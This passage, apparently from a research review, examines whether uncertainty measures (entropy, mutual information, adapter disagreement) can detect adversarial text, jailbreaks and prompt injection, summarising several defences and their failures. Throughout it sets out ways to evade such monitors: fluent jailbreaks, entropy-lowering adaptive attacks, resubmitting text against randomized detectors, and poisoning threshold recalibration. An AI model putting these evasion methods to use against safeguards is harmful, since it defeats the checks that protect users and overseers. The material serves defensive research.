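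TokUR draws its samples by adding random noise to the attention weights of a trained model. It does not fit this noise to the training data, so these are only loosely posterior samples. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mutual information summed over tokens separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.829. Predictive entropy reached 0.825 and expected entropy 0.824, so measuring disagreement between samples added almost nothing. The standard setting uses only two samples, which makes estimates of mutual information about 50% too low on average. Zhang and colleagues warn that summing over tokens can miss contradictions between consecutive steps of an argument.

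Single-pass entropy takes less compute than mutual information. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (*Distilling What Matters*, 2026) argue that it can replace mutual information when every posterior sample is very confident, because expected entropy is then close to zero and mutual information nearly equals predictive entropy. But they also assume that the single-pass prediction is close to the average of the samples. That assumption fails when confident samples disagree, which is the case a detector needs to catch.

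### Sampling answers is not sampling weights

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Anyone with access to a chatbot can therefore ask a question ten times and see how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy does this by meaning rather than wording. It groups the answers that mean the same thing and, in its simplest form, computes

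$$-\sum_c \hat p(c)\log \hat p(c)$$

where $\hat p(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. "It's Leeds" and "The city is Leeds" count as one answer, whereas token-level scores would treat the difference in wording as uncertainty.

All these answers come from one set of weights, so their variety doesn't show disagreement between posterior samples. Suppose someone asks four adapters to name a UK city, and they answer only "Leeds" or "Glasgow".

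| Behaviour of the four adapters | Semantic entropy of one adapter | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives either city half the time | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two always say Leeds, two always say Glasgow | 0 | 0.693 |

Repeated answers from one adapter would look uncertain in the first case and certain in the second, the reverse of what mutual information measures. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen adapter wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because half the answers would be "Leeds" in both.

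Varying the question can also produce a spread of answers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that asks a model several questions about the same post and measures how much the answers differ. This spread reflected disagreement between human raters that the confidence of a single answer did not. It could help find debatable posts, but it too comes from a single set of weights.

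Repeated answers may also vary too little to be useful. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions to test four models that reason before answering. Rephrasing the question or asking the model how confident it was rarely did better than repeating the question. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward. In their simplified account, training multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward and a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its original probabilities.

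If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up with a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 when $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.2$, ten sampled answers would all agree more than 90% of the time, even if the reward favoured the wrong one.

### Why a jailbreak need not make the model unsure

An adversarial film review makes a classifier give a wrong label. A jailbreak makes a language model give an answer that its developers wanted it to withhold. That answer can be accurate and fluent, so there is no equivalent of the wrong label.

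Some adversarial prompts contain strings of nonsense, which look unusual, but others are ordinary prose. For these fluent prompts, the first premise of the argument for detection, that attacks move a text away from the training data, may not hold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a filter that flags prompts a language model predicts poorly. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks, 346 of them successful, at any of five thresholds.

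The second premise, that posterior samples disagree far from the data, is also less secure. Adapters share a base model, including whatever it learned about refusing, so a prompt that gets past that training may do so for every adapter. Disagreement seems most likely when a prompt only just works, so that some samples begin with a refusal and others with an answer.

Averaging mutual information over a whole answer could hide such a split. If half the adapters are certain to open with a refusal and half with "Sure", mutual information is 0.693 at the first token. Once "Sure" is part of the text, all the adapters may agree on how to continue. The mean over a 200-token answer would then be 0.0035, and the mean of the top 7% of tokens would be only 0.05. A jailbreak detector might therefore work better if it used only the first few tokens. However, a stronger attack that makes every adapter open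 with "Sure" would remove the disagreement there too.

### Planted instructions that change a label

Prompt injection lies between the two kinds of attack. The attacker puts instructions into a text that the model is only supposed to process, such as a news article it has to classify. The model mislabels the article, as with an altered review, but does so by following an instruction.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested whether low confidence reveals prompt-injection attacks, using a single pass and no posterior samples. Across three large language models classifying AG News articles, one minus the highest probability separated hijacked answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, and entropy did about as well.

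With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the detector missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by one simple planted note, despite those excellent-looking figures. Most clean answers were almost certain, so the threshold depended on the few that weren't. In one set of tests, the threshold was a top probability between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the model, and a hijacked answer at 0.73 went undetected. The results also depended on which clean articles were used to set the threshold. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly set one model's threshold with 100 random articles, the share of hijacks missed mostly ranged from 24% to 64%.

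When the attack was a note worded to raise the model's confidence, a second large language model almost never exposed it, choosing the same wrong label in 99% to 100% of the cases where the note had hijacked the first. The models came from different companies, so adapters on a single base model would probably agree at least as often. But Jev 1.14, a model built only for choosing between options, gave the attacker's label in 10% to 12% of the same cases.

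### LightDefense: treating certainty as the warning

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, use perturbed prompts, not posterior samples. They make several variants of a prompt, have one fixed model answer each and compute

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \ne j} s(Y_j, Y_i)$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two outputs and the sum compares output $Y_j$ with the $k$ others. A low $U$ means that the model responds in much the same way to every variant.

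Yang and colleagues found that harmful prompts had low uncertainty, with a correlation of −0.86 between $U$ and harmfulness. This is the opposite of what the Bayesian argument for altered text predicts. They suggest this is because harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous language. Standard wording in the outputs could also explain the low uncertainty, since a model that refuses every variant of a prompt with the same apology would get a low $U$. The harmfulness ratings came from Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic language, which may miss a dangerous request that is politely worded.

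LightDefense uses the score to decide how strongly to intervene. It raises the probability of tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry", in the first few steps of the answer. The strength of this push is

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } U > \tau \\ \beta e^{\tau - U} & \text{if } U \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The strength jumps from zero to $\beta$ at the threshold $\tau$ and never exceeds $2.72\beta$, because both $U$ and $\tau$ lie between 0 and 1. In practice, the score mostly determines whether the strength is zero, and has less effect on its size above the threshold.

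The table shows how often five attacks succeeded on two older chat models, before and after the defence.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 83% / 2% | 97.8% / 96.2% |
| Llama 2 | 32% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.7% / 97.5% |

The push towards refusal probably stops most of the attacks, and the uncertainty score probably limits the side effects. SafeDecoding, which also shifts token probabilities but has no uncertainty score, cut success rates on Vicuna to between 0% and 9%. It answered only 92.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 96.2% for LightDefense. But $U$ could also be low for a harmless question with one short answer, such as the capital of France, because the outputs should be nearly identical for every variant. LightDefense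 would then push the model towards refusing to answer.

### Entropy inside the model

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful prompts in a single pass, before the model writes anything. They applied the model's final output step to its internal state at eight layers, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a rough next-token prediction, and therefore an entropy, for each prompt position at each of those layers.

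Average entropy did not reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For one pair of prompt collections, its AUROC was 0.889 on Qwen3-8B but 0.617 on Gemma-7B, and the maximum entropy also varied between models. The trend in entropy was more useful. Nikolenko and colleagues measured it by counting how often entropy moved in the expected direction from one token to the next, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The expected direction, which they had to learn from example prompts, was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

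The table gives AUROCs for this count, averaged over harmful prompts from three collections. The last column replaces the ordinary harmless prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Entropy in harmful prompts | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falls | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | Falls | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | Rises | 0.759 | 0.436 |

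With the look-alikes, the score did worse than guessing, flagging harmless prompts more readily than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether its content is harmful. They did not compare it with simple features such as length or topic, which might explain some of the high figures. They also did not check whether any prompt produced a forbidden answer. The Llama and Gemma versions they used were base models, which are not trained to refuse requests, so the prompts had no safeguard to defeat. They describe the result as a diagnostic finding, not a finished detector, and do not claim that the score measures epistemic uncertainty.

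In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitor the entropy of attention weights while the model writes, again without posterior samples. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and their entropy is high when the model draws on many tokens about equally. This entropy does not measure the model's uncertainty about the next word. Dang and colleagues reject the raw value as a sign of risk because harmless prompts can also spread attention widely, while short malicious ones can concentrate it.

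TERM instead measures the change from the prompt's own starting level:

$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

$H_t$ is the attention entropy over the most recent tokens, $H_{\text{base}}$ is its value at the end of the prompt, and $\delta$ is a margin that excludes small rises. If the entropy stays raised over many tokens, TERM weakens or reverses the contribution of one layer. Across seven kinds of attack, it blocked an average of 97.0% of attacks on one of the three main models and 98.4% on another, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the seven defences Dang and colleagues compared it with. These figures measure the whole intervention rather than the entropy signal alone. Dang and colleagues don't treat that signal as a label of harmfulness, since it can also stay high while the model answers a harmless request.

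### The missing test of Bayesian language models

A search of research papers found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests Bayesian adapters or adapter ensembles on adversarial prompts, and no prompt classifier with a Bayesian head, which samples the weights of the classifier's last layers. Work on Bayesian adapters has focused on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, as in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had mostly validated Bayesian language models on single- or multiple-choice questions.

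Uncertainty-based detection is easier to start with on a prompt classifier than on the chat model itself. The classifier reads each prompt before the chat model does and labels it harmful or harmless. A jailbreak that gets through has caused an ordinary misclassification, so the results for dropout on BERT are more relevant to the classifier than to the chat model. The attacker's task is also harder, because the prompt has to fool the classifier and still work on the chat model.

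For the chat model itself, whether disagreement between adapters reveals a jailbreak would depend largely on what the adapters learned. Adapters fine-tuned on mathematics would inherit the same refusal behavior from the base model and would probably differ little over a jailbreak. Adapters trained on different examples of when to refuse might disagree about a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way. To test this, researchers would have to check which attacks worked, include harmless prompts that resemble them, and compare the adapters' mutual information with the entropy of a single pass.

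## Where uncertainty-based detection fails

A detector computes entropy, mutual information and KL divergence only from the posterior samples' predictions, so any two texts with the same predictions get the same scores. Suppose ten samples all give the positive class a probability of 0.98, both for a glowing review and for a complaint that an attacker has reworded. Both texts then have a predictive entropy of 0.098 nats, and their mutual information, softmax variance and KL scores are all zero. Combining the scores or training a second model on them can't tell the two texts apart, because their scores are identical.

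### Samples that are too alike

Sampled models may agree because they are almost the same model. With dropout, for example, every thinned network makes the same confident mistake in some regions far from the training data. Networks trained separately can also end up alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles on graphs rather than text. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

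Larger models may have less disagreement to measure. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, considered several groups of $M$ networks, where each group predicts with the average of its members. The mutual information across all the networks splits into two parts:

$$I(\text{label};\text{network}) = \underbrace{I(\text{label};\text{group})}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I(\text{label};\text{network}\mid\text{group})}_{\text{within groups}}$$

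As the group size $M$ grows, every group's average approaches the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/M$, as the variance of an average does. If single networks had a mutual information of 0.326 nats, groups of 16 would have about 0.02. A detector that compared only the group averages would miss the disagreement inside the groups.

Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. Widening small networks trained on handwritten digits lowered their mutual information, while accuracy stayed about the same. The wider networks were still slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, so lower scores can still rank inputs well. With explicit groups built from 24 image classifiers, however, AUROC slowly fell as the groups grew.

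### Errors that come from shared training

Samples of a text classifier also tend to agree because they usually start from the same pretrained model. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), a study of image models, points out that ensemble members with the same pretrained layers all use the same features, so they can differ only in how they weight them. If BERT's pretrained layers represent a substituted word as praise, every classifier fine-tuned on top of them may treat it as praise.

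*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that ensemble members disagreed less when they shared a larger fraction of their training before branching. Low-rank adapters branch only after pretraining, so they fall at the low-disagreement end of this trend. Disagreement also fell as models grew, though more slowly than the error caused by their limited size. That error never appears as disagreement, because no model of that size can avoid it.

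Adding more samples of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), several small classifiers shared one RoBERTa model, and their predictions converged when they all had the same dropout rate and adapter rank. Five classifiers with varied settings measured epistemic uncertainty better than fifteen with the same settings.

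A defender could instead compare models from different companies, as *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But such models often make the same mistakes, even on text that isn't adversarial. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models that came from the same company, shared an architecture or were accurate. Comparing more accurate classifiers may therefore catch a smaller share of their errors.

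Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula applies to an attack on two classifiers. If the attack fools each classifier half the time and their errors are independent, it fools both 25% of the time. This rises to 34% with a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, and to 31.5% with a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families. In that test, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models shared a family and 8.9% when they didn't, so the second model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

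Attackers can also aim for mistakes that models share. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, made images of digits that fooled a dropout network no matter which units dropout turned off. Of these images, 90% also fooled a second network trained on different data. Dong and colleagues found, using pairs of classifiers, that text attacks also transfer between models, though less reliably.

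When the models agree on both labels and probabilities, a defender needs another source of information. ADDMU's masking score and RTD-Guard get it by changing the text and classifying it again. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of two models to find false claims that both had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

### Bayesian networks under adaptive attack

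Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tried ordinary and adaptive attacks on image classifiers with four ways of sampling the posterior:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest to the exact posterior
- Monte Carlo dropout
- ordinary variational inference, with independent weights
- function-space variational inference, which works with distributions over the functions a network computes, not over its weights

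The attacker knew the whole model and could draw posterior samples from it. The fast gradient attack took one step, and PGD took 40. A third attack, PGD+, used 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower predictive entropy, without exceeding the limit on pixel changes.

Half the test images were clean and half were adversarial. The detector rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy, and Feng and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results to get the average selective accuracy. Random rejection gives 50%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector that rejects a share $r$ of the images leaves an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$ until all the adversarial ones are gone. Its average is therefore

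$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 0.85$$

By the same reasoning, a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores about 15%. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, but they assume that accuracy changes linearly. The table lists the average selective accuracy (%) for the fast gradient attack, PGD and PGD+, in that order.

| Sampling method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) |
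|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 / 63.2 / 60.2 | 76.2 / 47.7 / 41.3 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 / 24.6 / 27.3 | 75.3 / 31.9 / 28.9 | 77.0 / 22.9 / 19.7 |
| Variational inference | 75.0 / 35.3 / 20.3 | 62.0 / 30.7 / 24.9 | 82.4 / 19.8 / 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 / 38.8 / 17.5 | 69.6 / 30.9 / 24.2 | 85.2 / 20.8 / 20.1 |

The detectors worked against the one-step attack, though some results exceed 85% because the classifier still labelled some of the altered images correctly. Against PGD, every method except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much worse than random rejection. PGD isn't designed to lower entropy, but it makes the classifier so confident in the wrong label that the detector rejects clean images first.

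Feng and colleagues write that all the methods came close to the minimum, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above 60% on digits, so a better approximation of the posterior seems to help. However, they could only run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with about 100,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as BERT has.

Two choices may have made the detectors look worse. The attacks could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, and smaller changes might have been easier to detect. Feng and colleagues also used only predictive entropy, which iterative attacks easily lower. They left out mutual information because an earlier check had shown no advantage for it.

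In that check, Feng and colleagues re-examined Smith and Gal's detection experiment on photographs of cats and dogs and found three errors in its code. The network's normalisation layers used statistics from the test images, the code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, and the attack applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. The extra softmax turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, which can weaken an attack by distorting its gradients. As a result of the errors, the network accepted noisy images and rejected clean and adversarial ones, which made detection look better than it was. After the errors were fixed, neither mutual information nor predictive entropy beat random rejection.

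Smith and Gal's AUROCs are therefore no longer good evidence that mutual information detects attacks better than entropy. The malware results and the tests of softmax variance on text came from other experiments, so this correction doesn't affect them. But coding errors can make any defence look strong. When Feng and colleagues repaired the PGD attack in another re-check, the tested networks' accuracy on digits fell from a reported 97% to 2%.

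Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack evaded a dropout-based image detector 98% of the time, though it had to change the images more than it did to evade the other nine detectors they tested. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports that small changes to images nearly erased the difference in predictive entropy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Rusert found that the RedHerring attack made three text detectors flag correctly classified texts, cutting the detectors' accuracy by 39 to 62 percentage points on average.

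### Whether text is harder to attack

Most of this evidence comes from images, where an attacker can follow the gradient of the detection score and adjust every pixel slightly. Someone defending a text classifier can argue that this doesn't work on text, because the attacker has to swap whole words or letters, keep the meaning and test each candidate with a query. A website can also limit queries and hide the detector's score.

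Dong and colleagues' experiment with two classifiers gives this reply some support. Their adaptive attack rarely fooled both classifiers, but did much better when the two networks had similar designs, so the difficulty came partly from the difference between the models. Far-boundary attacks needed few extra queries, which also suggests that attackers can change a score with little extra effort.

RedHerring uses only added words and queries, so the discrete nature of text edits is not enough to protect a detector's score. But RedHerring is designed to trigger an alarm, while the attacker who matters most here wants to avoid one. Lowering uncertainty may be harder than raising it, as the work on Bayesian predictive models found with images. RedHerring also had access to both models' confidence scores, and none of the three detectors used posterior samples. The direct test would be an attack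 that searches for word swaps that flip BERT's label while keeping dropout variance low, which Yin and colleagues did not try.

The randomness of dropout could help either the detector or the attacker. It makes the score noisy, so an attacker can't easily tell whether a swap has improved it. But if the detector draws new masks each time, the attacker can resubmit the same text until it passes. A text that the detector flags 80% of the time has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Using the same masks for every submission would prevent this, but would also make the score easier to attack.

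### Defences against adaptive attacks

Adversarial training is the most obvious defence. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on the "uncertainty span", the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can produce with changes of a given size. They found that image classifiers trained to resist ordinary attacks had a narrower span, even without being trained specifically to protect their uncertainty. The training also made the classifiers less confident.

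A narrow span helps a detector only if clean and adversarial inputs have different spans. Ledda and colleagues also measured the entropy of single networks, as almost all work on uncertainty attacks does, because adversarially trained Bayesian models are hard to find. Feng and colleagues add that existing attempts at Bayesian adversarial training change the inference so much that it is no longer properly Bayesian.

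For text, Rusert tried two defences against RedHerring. Retraining a detector on RedHerring's output helped little. With RoBERTa as the classifier, it raised the detector's accuracy on such texts from 11.0% to 16.4%. A simple confidence check worked better. It overrules the detector when the classifier's confidence is above a limit, on the assumption that a real attack would have lowered that confidence. With a limit of about 0.9 on AG News, the check raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%.

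However, this check would automatically clear any attack that leaves the classifier more than 90% confident in the wrong label. That includes far-boundary attacks, where dropout variance adds the most to detection.

### False alarms on ordinary writing

A detector can also fail without an attacker. In theory, mutual information stays low for ambiguous sentences, but a classifier's uncertainty need not match a reader's. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* reports, from experiments with RoBERTa, that a model can be uncertain about text people find obvious and confident about text they dispute. A detector may therefore flag plain sentences, which look like pointless alarms to a moderator, and let contested ones through.

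New topics also raise uncertainty scores. The classifiers in Toure and Stephens's film-review ensemble, for example, tended to disagree more about unaltered news items than about reviews. Schweighofer and colleagues found that ordinary damage to images, such as noise and blur, raised the same scores.

Typing errors can produce the same input as a character-level attack. Reviews in dialect may contain words and constructions that were rare in the training data, but the experiments by Yin and colleagues don't show how often a detector would flag them. Yin and colleagues took their clean texts from the same collections as the training texts, so their 10% false positive rate applies only to writing of that kind.

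An average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a tenth of a website's users write in a dialect, and the detector flags 40% of their clean posts and 10% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 13%, but the dialect writers receive nearly a third of the false alarms.

Some detectors raise many false alarms even on standard datasets. Rusert's accuracy figures for unaltered texts imply false positive rates from 8% to 51%, depending on the detector, the classifier and the dataset.

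### How many alarms are real

ADDMU caught 67.1% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks on SST-2 at a 10% false positive rate. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.671}{0.001 \times 0.671 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0067$$

or about one in 150. Out of 100,000 texts, the detector would flag 67 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,990 clean ones. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need 84 hours to find the 67 attacks.

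The table shows what would change this, again for 100,000 texts of which 100 are adversarial.

| Attacks caught | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.1% | 10% | 67 | 9,990 | 0.67% |
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 9,990 | 0.99% |
| 67.1% | 1% | 67 | 999 | 6.3% |
| 67.1% | 0.067% | 67 | 67 | 50% |

Catching every attack would barely help, because almost all the alarms come from clean texts. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, but the last two rows are optimistic because they keep the detection rate at 67.1%, and a stricter threshold would lower it.

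Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a 1% false positive rate. Even a 1% rate is too high for a website where attacks are this rare. Measuring lower rates requires large samples of clean text. At a rate of 0.067%, a test would need about 15,000 clean texts to produce ten false alarms. Rusert's tests on SST-2 used 436 clean texts, which would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

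The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. During a spam campaign in which one post in ten is adversarial, ADDMU's 67.1% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate would make 43% of alarms real. Once the campaign ends and attacks become rarer, more of the alarms would be false, and checking them could become a waste of time.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A 10% false positive rate holds only for texts like those the defender used to set the threshold. Users later discuss new films and adopt new slang, which can raise the scores of clean texts while the threshold stays the same. If the scores originally follow a bell curve and all rise by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate goes from 10% to 22%. With a stricter threshold, it goes from 1% to 3.4%.

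Scores can also drift down, which is harder to notice because alarms become rarer. If Kirsch's findings carry over to text, replacing a classifier with a larger one could lower the mutual information of every text. With the old threshold, the detector would flag fewer clean texts but miss more attacks, even if the new classifier's scores ranked attacks above clean texts just as well.

A defender can respond by regularly resetting the threshold with recent texts, but a small sample can make the new threshold unreliable, as Yao and colleagues found with sets of 100 articles. Recent texts may also include attacks, possibly planted to raise the threshold. Suppose a defender always flags the highest-scoring 10% of recent posts, and an attacker adds odd but harmless posts until they make up 5% of the total. If these all score higher than ordinary posts, they account for half the flagged posts.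 The threshold then rises until only about 5% of ordinary posts exceed it, and an attack that would have scored just above the old threshold goes undetected.
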